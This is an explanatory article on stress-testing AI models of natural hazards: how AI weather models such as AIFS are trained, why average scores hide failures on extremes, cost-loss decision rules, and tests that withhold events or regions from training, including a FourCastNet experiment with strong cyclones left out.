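# Stress-testing AI models of natural hazards: scenarios, causal learning and independent review

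## What AI hazard and impact models do, and why average accuracy is not enough

A hazard model forecasts features of a dangerous natural event, such as a flood's peak, a cyclone's wind speed or a wildfire's reach. An impact model estimates the harm the event will do, given who and what is in its path. For more than half a century, forecasters have computed the weather behind most of these hazards from the equations of atmospheric motion, while specialists have estimated the likely damage largely from experience and field surveys. Since 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) models that learn from past data have changed weather forecasting quickly and damage estimation more slowly.

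Stress-testing such a model means running it under severe or changed conditions, chosen to find where it fails. Developers already publish accuracy scores, but these are mostly averages over the whole globe and every day in the test period, while a warning service depends on how accurate the model is on a handful of those days.

### From observations to a warning

Suppose heavy rain is a few days away from a river valley. The forecast begins with observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources. These observations leave gaps, so a forecasting centre blends them with its latest short-range forecast. Meteorologists call this process data assimilation. It produces the analysis, a complete gridded estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, which serves as the initial state for a weather model. The model steps this state forward in time to predict rainfall for the coming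 days. A river model then uses the predicted rainfall to calculate flow and water level, which make up the hazard forecast.

Water level alone is a poor measure of harm. To estimate damage, the next step lays the flooded area over a map of people, houses and roads (the exposure) and applies an estimate of how badly a given depth of water harms each of them (the vulnerability). An agency then decides whether to issue a warning, and residents decide how to respond.

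Reichstein, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence*, argue that the effectiveness of this sequence depends largely on its weakest step. Their main case is the July 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr valley. The weather services' forecast and warning were timely and correct, but nobody anticipated the impact, and the authorities did not take adequate preventive measures. A few weeks earlier, a similar weather event in north-eastern Germany had done almost no damage, because the land there is less hilly and its sandier soils absorb rain faster. Even the models that compute how flood water moves partly failed in the Ahr valley, because they left out debris and changes in the shape of the ground.

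AI is now used at every link in the chain, though unevenly. It has gone furthest in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model is the usual benchmark, put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation in February 2025. A version that issues 51 forecasts at a time followed on 1 July, and ECMWF runs it alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). At the start of the chain, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that skips the analysis and forecasts directly from observations, within minutes of their arrival. Further along, machine learning models predict floods on rivers without gauges, and wildfire risk from satellite data, weather and human factors.

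Camps-Valls, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Extreme Event Modeling and Understanding*, list injuries, affected households and crop losses among the impacts to predict. A recent project, *From extreme weather to agricultural consequences with agentic AI* (2026), uses AI agents to link a hurricane forecast to the crops in its path. It is motivated by the work specialists now repeat for every storm: retrieving weather records, locating parcels of land, matching them to crops and compiling the exposure figures. Still, Reichstein and colleagues found that most machine-learning effort had gone into hazards rather than impacts. One obstacle is that socioeconomic data are seldom available at a finer resolution than the district, and many records of past damage are held by national agencies and insurers in archives closed to the public. An impact model will therefore usually have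 fewer and poorer examples to learn from than a weather model.

### How an AI weather model learns

A physics-based model computes the weather from equations of motion, heat and water. *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science* (Kelp, Arzani and colleagues, 2026) points out that scientists can trace such a model's errors to specific physical assumptions. An AI weather model is a large neural network whose internal numbers the developers adjust until its outputs match past weather. It contains no such equations, and its internal numbers need not correspond to any physical process.

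The past weather comes from a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction that blends historical observations with a physics-based model. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, a reanalysis uses one forecasting model and one assimilation system for the whole period, so that changes in method are not mistaken for changes in climate. The usual choice, ERA5, begins in 1940 and has a resolution of 31 km. Its successor, ERA6, will have a resolution of 14 km, and ECMWF expects the first data towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026). Reanalysis is convenient because it is global and complete, but Kelp and colleagues warn that it also smooths the atmosphere and can suppress sharp gradients and extremes. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would reproduce that smoothing too, and a score against ERA5 would not reveal it.

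AIFS shows how the training goes. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe the procedure for the single-forecast version:

1. The network receives two ERA5 states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the later one.
2. The training program compares the prediction with what ERA5 holds for that time, squares the differences, and averages them with weights for each variable and height.
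3. It adjusts the network slightly to reduce that average, then repeats the procedure, for 260,000 steps in all, on data from 1979 to 2022.
4. In a second phase the network's own output becomes its next input. The chain grows from one step to twelve, or 72 hours, so that the network learns to work from its own imperfect forecasts. This phase uses ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022.

A ten-day forecast consists of forty such steps and takes about two and a half minutes on a single AI processor. This speed also makes it practical to run a trained model through many test cases.

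However, nothing in the network guarantees that its forecasts make physical sense. The earlier AIFS forecast negative rainfall, and it forecast more convective rain (the part that comes from rising air) than total rain. Over Europe it predicted too much drizzle and too few rainfalls above 10 mm. The revised version passes its outputs through simple functions that turn negative rain into zero and make convective rain a fraction of the total, and its precipitation forecasts improved substantially. Moldovan and colleagues did not try to enforce conservation of mass or energy.

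### One forecast or many

A deterministic model gives one forecast for each initial state. If its training minimises squared error, that forecast drifts towards the average of the possible futures. Take a storm with an even chance of dropping 100 mm of rain on a valley or missing it altogether. A forecast of 100 mm has an expected squared error of ½ × 0² + ½ × 100² = 5,000, and so does a forecast of zero. A forecast of 50 mm has an expected squared error of 2,500. The best-scoring answer is an amount of rain that will certainly not fall. In general, for an uncertain outcome Y and a forecast x,

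E[(Y − x)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − x)²,

where E denotes the expected value and Var the variance. The forecast controls only the last term, which vanishes when x equals the mean of Y.

Meteorologists call a spatial version of this the double penalty. A sharp forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized once for missing the real storm and again for predicting one where there was none. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) calculate how much flattening this penalty rewards. Suppose the true quantity and the forecast both vary around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and σ and a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ, which is smallest when σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, the best-scoring forecast therefore varies only 60% as much as the weather. Its expected squared error is 0.64, against 0.80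 for a forecast with the same correlation and realistic variability.

GraphCast, Google's deterministic model, produced a forecast of winter storm Eunice in February 2022 that was too weak and too smooth three and a half days ahead. Subich and colleagues retrained the model with a loss function that no longer rewards smoothing, which reduced the finest scale it represented realistically from 1,250 km to 160 km. The blurring therefore comes mostly from the training target, and developers can reduce it.

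The more common remedy is an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread shows the uncertainty. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble runs 50 copies of the model with slightly different initial states and small random changes to the physics. An AI ensemble needs another source of variation. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) trains three networks and randomly switches off parts of each one at every step, so that 17 runs of each give 51 different forecasts. The training uses a proper score, whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities, so hedging towards the middle no longer improves the expected score.

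Cheon's example is 19 July 2022, when England passed 40 °C for the first time on record. Five days ahead, the ensemble mean forecast temperatures 7.7 °C above normal across England and northern France, compared with 9.35 °C later recorded in ERA5. The individual forecasts ranged from 4.1 to 12.1 °C above normal, so they included the actual heat even though the mean was too low. One heatwave, chosen afterwards, is weak evidence that the spread is generally reliable, but it illustrates what a user misses by looking only at the mean.

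### What an average conceals

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 papers and concluded that AI models now match or beat physics-based ones on most headline scores, but that their advantage on extremes remains contested. GraphCast beat ECMWF's single physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets, and GenCast, an AI ensemble, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320. Sonny-ENS, Cheon's much smaller system, beat the same ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for). That last comparison is somewhat biased toward Sonny-ENS, because it started from ERA5 while the ECMWF ensemble started from the operational analysis. Starting Sonny-ENS from an operational analysis raised its error by 9–14% on the first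 day, but by very little after day ten.

None of these percentages says much about rare events, for a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose a model makes an error of 1 unit in 999 ordinary cases and an error of 10 units in one extreme case. Its mean absolute error is

(999 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 1,000 = 1.009.

A tenfold error on the extreme case raises the mean absolute error by only 0.9%. Root-mean-square error gives large misses more weight, but it still rises by only about 4.8%. If the same model improves by 5% on ordinary days, its mean absolute error falls to 0.959, and a league table would rank it above a rival that makes an error of 1 unit every time, including on the extreme case. Training has the same weakness, because it also minimises an average.

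Messori and colleagues' comparison by type of event shows where accuracy on extremes differs from average accuracy. The extremes it covers are of a kind found in the training data.

| Type of event | AI models usually better | Physics-based models usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme temperature | Tropics, summer heat, short to medium lead times | High latitudes, and many land areas at longer lead times |
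| Extreme wind | Point-by-point scores in some regions | Peak winds in storms |
| Heavy rain | High-resolution forecasts, location of the heaviest rain | Extreme amounts, when each model gives a single forecast |
| Tropical cyclones | Track | Intensity |

AI models generally predict well where and when a hazard will occur, but physics-based models still predict its intensity better. This is a problem for estimating damage, which depends heavily on peak intensity. For record-breaking events, the evidence is narrower and so far favours physics-based models, although few independent studies have tested AI ensembles on them.

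Forecasters do not always prefer the model with the lowest average error. When ECMWF upgraded AIFS in 2026, the new single-forecast version produced less smoothed forecasts, but their root-mean-square errors were slightly higher. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) still considered the new version more useful.

### Three ways for conditions to be new

A learned model is dependable only where its inputs, and the relation between inputs and outcome, resemble those in the training data. Conditions that differ from the training data in either way are called out of distribution. The term covers at least three situations, and a model that passes a test for one can fail in another.

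An AI model may have to forecast a higher river level or a hotter day than any in the record. Whether such an event is new to the model depends on the area its training data covers. A temperature that is unprecedented in one region may be ordinary in another, and a global model has trained on both. Testers can simulate unprecedented events by withholding the largest ones from training and then evaluating the model's forecasts of them. They can also score the model on record-breaking events that occurred after its training period ended.

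In a **new combination**, each input lies within its familiar range, but the inputs have never occurred together. For example, moderate rain, saturated soil, melting snow and a high tide at the river mouth might each be unremarkable. Checking the variables one at a time will not flag the case. The record cannot cover every combination, because five variables, each divided into ten bands, allow 100,000 of them, while forty years contain about 14,600 days. Many of the combinations are physically impossible, but many possible ones will be missing from the record. Testing them requires building scenarios, which are fully specified sets of conditions that need never have occurred.

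A model can fail when the relation between its inputs and the outcome changes, even if the inputs look normal. Kelp and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts ground-level ozone mainly from its correlation with temperature, and fails once emissions or wildfire smoke alter that correlation. A new dam could make a river model fail in the same way.

AIFS has run into this problem twice without any unusual weather. After its launch in 2025, it began to produce what its developers called "rain pox", blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) attributed this partly to a new version of the physics-based system, which had changed the soil moisture in the initial state. The physics-based system was upgraded again in 2026 to improve its treatment of ocean and sea ice. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, report that the existing AIFS made errors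 in near-surface temperature up to 20% larger when started from the upgraded analysis. The better description of the atmosphere made the AI forecast worse because the network had learned patterns specific to the old system. Further training on several months of data from the new system reversed most of the deterioration, though not in the Arctic, where the developers had little winter data to train on.

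Testing a model on whole regions and periods withheld from its training exposes some failures of this sort. In a more direct test, called an intervention, the tester changes one input, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the forecast responds in a way consistent with physics. Some researchers also hope to prevent these failures by building models on causal predictors, which are inputs that help cause the outcome rather than merely correlate with it.

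The relation between a hazard and the damage it causes also changes. The same depth of water does less harm in a town that has raised its electrical wiring since the last flood, and even a perfect river forecast would not show this difference. The step from hazard to damage therefore needs its own tests.

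## Stating the intended use before testing

Testers need to know which decision a hazard model should support before they can test it fairly. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (Farajpoor and Narimani, 2026) discusses two flood products with different uses. A satellite map of flooded land helps inspectors and repair crews even if it arrives after the flood peaks. A warning has to arrive before the peak, so the model can use only the rainfall, upstream flow and weather forecasts available when the warning goes out. An accurate map is therefore no evidence that the same system could have given the warning.

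A statement of use sets out in writing the decision a model should support and the place, season, lead time and range of conditions it should cover. It also lists who will act on the forecast and what they would use without the model.

### What the statement contains

A statement of intended use starts with the hazard and the exact quantity to forecast. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agriculture minister who wants to help farmers choose dry days for harvesting. The minister picks a leading global model because it has a low root-mean-square error for rainfall amount. But the model often predicts drizzle on dry days, so it forecasts more than twice as many wet days as occur, leaving farmers few days to harvest. The minister had not checked how well the model forecast whether any rain would fall, which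 is what the farmers' decision depended on.

It is also better to set a threshold where the consequences really change, such as at the top of a levee. If a dry spell means less than 5 mm of rain in ten days, a model that gives no chance of one scores perfectly when 5.1 mm falls but not when 4.9 mm falls, a difference a farmer would hardly notice. Where the consequences have no clear point of change, Aitken and colleagues recommend checking that small changes in the threshold do not greatly alter the results.

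The stated use should include the place and season because a model's errors vary with both. The lead time must be long enough for people to act on the forecast. A rainfall forecast meant to guide the choice of seed must arrive before the farmer buys the seed. For an evacuation, the lead time must cover collecting the data, running the model, making the decision and moving people. The range of conditions should include the severe cases in which the forecast matters most, even if the record contains none.

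The statement then names the action and who takes it. Aitken and colleagues ask forecasters to identify at least one valuable decision the forecast could change at the lead time tested. They also want testers to score the advice users receive, including the rule that triggers it. A skilful set of probabilities may lose most of its skill when a forecaster condenses it into a single number for a text message.

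Finally, the statement includes what people would use without the new model. In another of Aitken and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a government pays millions of dollars for a rainfall model that beats climatology (the historical distribution of weather for that place and date) by 30%, when free open-source models would have beaten climatology by 45%. The alternative should also receive the same information as the new model. Farajpoor and Narimani cite a test of H2O-Net, a system for mapping water in satellite images, which scored 60.9% on overlap with the true water area, against 42.6% for a standard network using the same three colour bands. Adding a near-infrared band raised H2O-Net's score to 74.5%. The gap between the first two scores reflects the method, but the further gain came from data the standard network did not have.

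### When a probability is high enough to act

This section and later ones use an invented river as an example. An AI model forecasts the river's peak flow 48 hours ahead and the probability that it will overtop the levee protecting a town. The river overtops the levee at 1,300 m³/s. The highest peak in the model's training data is 1,000 m³/s. Evacuating the town costs 1 million in the local currency and avoids a loss of 10 million if the flood comes.

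Let C be the cost of protecting, L the loss that protection would avoid, and p the probability of the event. Damage that happens either way, such as flooded houses, does not affect the choice. Protecting costs C whatever happens. Not protecting costs L if the event occurs and nothing if it does not, which is pL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when

C < pL, or equivalently p > C/L.

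This is the cost–loss rule. For the invented town, C/L is 1/10, so it should evacuate when the probability of overtopping exceeds 10%.

Now suppose the true chance is 12% and the model gives 5%. The town stays put, at an expected loss of 0.12 × 10 million = 1.2 million, although evacuating would have cost only 1 million. The mistake therefore costs an expected 0.2 million each time. In general, a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold costs |pL − C| in expectation, and a forecast on the right side costs nothing extra, however inaccurate it is. If the model had given 40%, the town would have correctly evacuated. Yet forecasting 40% instead of the true 12% raises the expected Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast, sixteen times as much as forecasting 5% does.

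The probability threshold for acting on a forecast varies from user to user. In an example from *GenCast* (2023), an agency can stage relief supplies before a heatwave for 1/20 of the loss they would prevent, so it should act when the probability of a heatwave reaches 5%. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) treats a cost-to-loss ratio of 1/10 as typical for users of weather warnings.

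The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Among 137 studies of AI applied to hazards, Farajpoor and Narimani found that only 16 reported any method for handling uncertainty, and only two explicitly calibrated their probabilities.

A single forecast is harder to use because it gives every user the same yes or no. With an ensemble, a forecaster can count the members that exceed the threshold (6 out of 50 makes 12%) and let each user apply their own trigger. Meteorologists measure the benefit as relative economic value:

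V = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E*)

Here E is the average expense when the user follows the forecast, counting C for every hit or false alarm and L for every miss. E₀ is the expense of the cheaper fixed policy, always protecting or never protecting, and E* is the expense with perfect forecasts. A value of 1 is perfect, and a value of 0 means the forecast saves nothing over the fixed policy. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast of unusually warm weather one day ahead had positive value only for cost–loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56. The ensemble had positive value from 0.01 to 0.71, so a user with a ratio of 0.03 would have gained only from the ensemble.

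Published values of this sort can be too high. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which tests forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead, tries every available probability trigger for each cost–loss ratio and reports the highest value. A town that fixed its trigger beforehand might do worse, especially if the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

The rule also minimises the average loss, which may not be what a town wants. Stephenson simulated a month of daily warnings for a hazard with a 1 in 30 chance each day and a cost–loss ratio of 1/10. Average losses were lowest when the system issued false alarms on 8% of the days without an event. The risk of a very large total loss was lowest when it issued them on 23% of those days. On the performance curve Stephenson assumed, that change raises the share of events caught from about 48% to 75%. A town that could not survive one missed flood may reasonably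 choose a trigger below C/L, and the statement should then record the choice and the reason.

### How the decision changes the ranking of models

Which of two models is better can depend on the cost of protection. Suppose that over the same period, with ten floods, model A catches nine and raises 20 false alarms, while model B catches seven and raises five. If each alarm leads to protection costing C and each missed flood causes a loss L, the total expense in units of L is 29r + 1 for A and 12r + 3 for B, where r = C/L. Model A is better when r is below about 0.12, and B is better above that. At r = 0.05 the totals are 2.45 for A and 3.6 for B, and at r = 0.25 they are 8.25 and 6.

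*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in ECMWF's own forecasts. It compared AIFS with IFS HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. In some southern European cities, IFS HRES caught more of the extreme events, which made it more valuable where protection was cheap relative to the loss. AIFS raised fewer false alarms, so it was more valuable where protection was expensive.

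According to their reproducibility package, Olivetti and colleagues (2026) compared temperature and wind forecasts for five days ahead, started between late February 2024 and 1 March 2025, with ERA5 at midnight and noon UTC. A Devdiscourse news summary, *AI and Traditional Forecasts Deliver Different Economic Benefits, Study Finds*, lists the twelve cities: Athens, Madrid, Milan, Rome, Seville and Valencia in Europe, and Bangkok, Delhi, Dhaka, Hanoi, Islamabad and Mumbai in Asia. For temperature, AIFS often had the higher value in Bangkok and Mumbai, while IFS HRES did better in Rome and Athens. Wind forecasts generally had less value than temperature forecasts.

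Olivetti and colleagues also extended the cost–loss framework to cover repeated mistakes. Several missed events in a row may do more damage than the same events far apart, because repairs are unfinished and emergency services are stretched. Repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond. The team therefore raised the penalty for consecutive errors, doubling or quadrupling it in some scenarios. The value of the forecasts often fell sharply, and some wind forecasts had little or no value left.

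World Bank reviewers re-ran the code for *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* (Singh and Singh, 2026) and reproduced all eight main figures and ten randomly chosen items from the appendix. This rules out many calculation errors, but one year provides only about 730 forecasts per city, few of them for extreme events. Using ERA5 may also favour AIFS, which was trained to reproduce it. The ranking for any one city is therefore tentative. The finding that the ranking depends on the cost–loss ratio is more secure, because it follows from the arithmetic whenever one model catches more events and the other raises fewer false alarms.

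### Fixing the comparison and pass marks in advance

A pass mark is the result a model must achieve before anyone uses it for the stated purpose. Before seeing any results, the tester should write down the pass mark, the comparison model, the observations that will count as the truth and the score to be used. Otherwise, the tester could try different choices until one favours the model. Suppose a model is no better than its rival, and each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a significant advantage. Over 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

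These choices can change which model ranks higher. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares AIFS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at weather stations. With the raw forecasts, the physics-based ensemble performed better in all three regions and at every lead time. After either of two statistical corrections, AIFS performed better in the tropics at every lead time, although at more than 70% of all stations the difference between the corrected forecasts was not statistically significant. A developer who chose between raw and corrected forecasts after seeing these results could support either model. The statement of use should therefore specify which comparison applies before testing; for a town that would correct its forecasts anyway, it is the corrected one. The choice of observations can also affect the result. Messori and colleagues cite AI models that performed well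 against ERA5 but had no advantage over physics-based models against station measurements.

Pass marks also have to cover false alarms. Aitken and colleagues imagine a developer who shows that a model predicted the start of the last three large floods to within a day. An agency invests in the model and prepares for the next flood it predicts, but that flood doesn't happen. The model had predicted ten floods, and the developer had reported only the three that happened. Scoring every forecast issued on a regular schedule would have revealed the seven false alarms.

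Sometimes a tester has a good reason to change the target, such as discovering a faulty gauge. Aitken and colleagues would allow this if the developer discloses the change and reports results under both the old and new definitions. They give more weight to a result when an independent group chose the target, or when the developer registered it publicly and then forecast events that had not yet happened. Formal registration is rare in weather forecasting. Physics-based forecasting partly made up for this with long-standing shared scores and real-time trials of finished models, but new measures of impact have no such tradition.

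### A statement of use for the invented river

The town's statement, written before testing, might read as follows. All its details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | River flooding caused by water overtopping the levee |
| Quantity | Peak flow, and the probability that it exceeds 1,300 m³/s |
| Place and season | The town's river gauge, October to April |
| Lead time | 48 hours |
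| Range of conditions | All flood peaks in that season, including peaks above 1,300 m³/s |
| Action | Evacuate when the probability exceeds 10% |
| Who acts | The town's emergency manager |
| Used instead | The regional flood office's physics-based river model, with the same rainfall forecast |
| Pass mark | An error on peak flow of no more than 10%, judged separately for each range of flows |

The two figures of 10% are unrelated. One is the probability that triggers an evacuation, and comes from the cost–loss rule. The other is the largest acceptable error in the forecast flow. At the height of the levee, that error is 130 m³/s, so a model that forecasts 1,170 m³/s would still pass if the river reached 1,300 and began to overtop the levee. The town therefore has to act on the probability, which should allow for errors of that size, rather than wait for a forecast above 1,300.

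Judging each range of flows separately prevents good forecasts of small floods from hiding bad forecasts of large ones. It also shows that the record contains no example of the flood for which the town most needs a warning, because the levee overtops at a flow 30% higher than any in the training data. The closest substitute is the largest floods in the record, provided the model was not trained on them.

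## Withholding events, regions and periods from training

Testers set part of the record aside before training and score the model only on that part. What the score means depends on how they choose that part.

### Why a random split flatters a model

The simplest method is to divide the data at random, with perhaps 80% for training and 20% for testing. This works when the examples are independent, like rolls of a die, but weather data are not, because one day's pressure map looks much like the previous day's. Similarly, neighbouring tiles cut from one satellite image of a flood share the same river, light and muddy water.

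Suppose a tester splits daily data in this way. The chance that both neighbours of a test day also fall in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so 96% of test days sit next to a day in the training data. Now take a model that has learned nothing about how weather works, and simply finds the neighbouring day and repeats its outcome. If daily outcomes have variance σ² and the correlation between successive days is ρ, its expected squared error is

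2σ²(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9 the error is 0.2σ², so the model appears to explain 80% of the variation. In a new year, with no neighbouring days to copy, its error would rise to about 2σ², twice the error of always forecasting the long-term average. A real network does some copying and some learning, and a random split cannot show how much of its accuracy comes from each.

Adding tiles doesn't make up for having few events, because ten thousand tiles from five floods still describe only five floods. Farajpoor and Narimani advise testers to treat the event or the river basin as the independent unit when they estimate the uncertainty of a score. Similarly, when many papers test models on the same familiar flood, their results together still cover only one flood.

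### Matching the split to the use

A random split suits some uses, such as filling gaps in a flood map of an area that inspectors have already partly surveyed. Other uses require withholding whole events, regions or periods. In their November 2026 review, Farajpoor and Narimani recorded the main test behind the headline result of each of the 137 hazard studies they covered. A study can appear in more than one row.

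| Data withheld | Use the result supports | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Filling gaps among places and dates already sampled | 48 (35.0%) |
| Whole events | The next flood, fire or storm | 31 (22.6%) |
| A period of time | A future season or year | 27 (19.7%) |
| A whole region | A place with no local training data | 25 (18.2%) |
| Blocks of neighbouring land | Unsampled land at some distance from the samples | 7 (5.1%) |
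| A sensor | A new satellite, or a substitute for the usual one | 2 (1.5%) |

The record is somewhat better when secondary experiments are included, with 98 of the studies (71.5%) testing a new event, region, period or sensor. But a secondary experiment does not make the headline score more relevant to a new place. The counts cover only the papers found by one set of database searches, and they do not measure how the models performed.

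The lack of sensor tests matters because cloud often hides a flood from optical satellites, and the mapping agency may then have to switch to radar. Some geospatial foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad archives of satellite data, are designed to accept data from many kinds of sensor. Yet none of the ten studies that adapted such a model to a hazard withheld a sensor in its main test.

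These tests have no fixed order of difficulty. Forecasting a later year can be harder than mapping a distant region that resembles the training region, and withholding one alpine valley proves little if the next valley stays in the training data. Most warning services need a combination of tests. A model meant for next winter's floods should be tested on several whole floods from later years, because a single event doesn't show how much the results vary. For linked hazards, such as a wildfire followed by a debris flow on the burned slope, Farajpoor and Narimani would withhold the complete chain.

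### How withheld data leak back in

Information from the test data can still reach the model after a careful split, probably most often through tuning. Developers train many versions of a model and keep the best. If they compare the versions on the test floods, those floods influence which version they choose. They need a third set of data for such choices, including the choice of warning threshold. They also need separate data for calibration. If they adjust the model's probabilities to match how often the test floods occurred, good calibration on those floods doesn't show that the model will be well calibrated on others.

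Pretraining data is harder to check. A developer may withhold data on a 2021 flood when adapting a foundation model that someone else pretrained on images of the same place and date. Farajpoor and Narimani ask developers to document any overlap, because withholding data during adaptation does not make the test independent of pretraining.

Inputs can also contain information from the future. Agencies correct rain gauge totals and revise river flows after the event, and a reanalysis becomes available only after a delay. A test that uses these later data gives the model better information than a forecaster would have had. Testers can avoid this by rebuilding the inputs as they stood when the forecast would have gone out. The comparison of Sonny-ENS with ECMWF's ensemble instead started the AI model from ERA5, a reanalysis, and Messori and colleagues note that early evaluations of AI weather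 models did the same.

Withholding a storm from a model that learns from sequences also requires deleting the samples just before it. If the model is trained to predict two steps ahead, the two samples preceding the storm still contain it as their target. Those samples were also deleted in the next experiment.

### Training a weather model without strong cyclones

A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record has no example of it. Testers can create an artificial one by deleting every comparable event from the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model from NVIDIA that predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead.

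The team started from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. It measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at sea level, in hectopascals (hPa), which falls as the storm intensifies. A pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above on the five-category scale. The team built five training sets:

- Full: all the data.
- NoTC: no samples with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed a quarter of the data.
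- Rand: a quarter of the data removed at random, with the same seasonal balance as NoTC but with all the strong cyclones kept.
- NoWP: strong cyclones removed only from the western Pacific.
- NoNA: strong cyclones removed only from the North Atlantic.

Networks trained from different random starting values differ slightly, so the team trained five on each training set. Each of the 25 networks took about seven days on four processors, or about 700 processor-days in all. The team tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours, its criterion for Category 5. It ran each network from 51 slightly different initial states, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

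The difference is clearest for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the Full and Rand versions had its pressure fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every NoTC forecast had Lee weaken at first and kept the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. In ERA5 the pressure fell to 960 hPa, according to a summary that Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues wrote for SIAM News, so the NoTC forecasts missed the peak by at least 20 hPa and would have given a forecaster no sign that anything was wrong.

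The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the NoTC version had some skill for the first day. Its predicted storm then abruptly intensified more slowly, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the crossing, NoTC weakened the storm, back towards the range in its training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable. The Full and Rand versions also underestimated the storms' intensity, though by much less.

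NoTC's training data had no strong cyclones and was a quarter smaller than Full's. Rand's training data was just as small as NoTC's, but Rand forecast the Category 5 storms about as well as Full did. NoTC therefore failed because of the missing cyclones, not the smaller training set.

This did not show up in the usual scores. Full, Rand and NoTC had similar errors for global and tropical weather and for Category 1–2 cyclones, and NoTC predicted the tracks of the strongest storms about as well as Full.

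A check on the range of the training data could also have missed the problem, because the NoTC set still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from large storms in the middle latitudes. These examples did not help the network, apparently because those storms work differently, and low pressure does not relate to the other variables as it does in a tropical cyclone. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its winds rise steeply as its pressure falls. In the middle latitudes, the link between pressure and wind is much looser, and very low pressure often occurs with light wind.

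Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts made physical sense. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a given pressure surface, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the circling wind, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a factor for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward effect of the circling motion and the Earth's rotation. The cyclones in ERA5 obey this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, neither the Full nor the NoTC forecasts did, and Full was not noticeably better. Full still forecast the storms fairly well, so the broken balance is unlikely to be what made NoTC fail, and forcing a network to respect it might not help with unseen storms.

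The versions that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did far better. NoWP and NoNA predicted that every test storm in the missing basin would strengthen, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. NoWP did about as well as Full on 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms. It did less well on the rest, perhaps because the western Pacific accounts for about half of the strong cyclones removed for NoTC. FourCastNet had evidently learned something about strong cyclones that was not tied to one place. A tester who withheld only strong Atlantic cyclones could therefore have concluded that the model can forecast Category 5 storms absent from its training data, when it can do so only if that data includes similar storms from another ocean.

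### Learning from storms elsewhere

A real flood provided a similar test. On 16 April 2024, a station in the United Arab Emirates recorded 259.5 mm of rain in 24 hours, reportedly a national record. Dubai Airport had 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. ERA5 shows a smoother event, with 60 mm in 12 hours averaged over a 100 km square around the city, but this was still nearly twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the data used to train the leading AI models.

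Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined how three of those models forecast the Dubai storm. GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm of rain five days ahead, and GraphCast predicted over 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, which its developers tuned for longer forecasts, predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Its low five-day figure therefore probably reflects smoothing more than the novelty of the event. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so these results are not evidence that AI models forecast such events better than physics-based models do.

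The storm was a new combination of conditions as well as a new extreme. The southerly wind and the humidity were each near the edge of the local range but within it. Together they produced a greater northward flow of moisture than at any time in the training data for the area.

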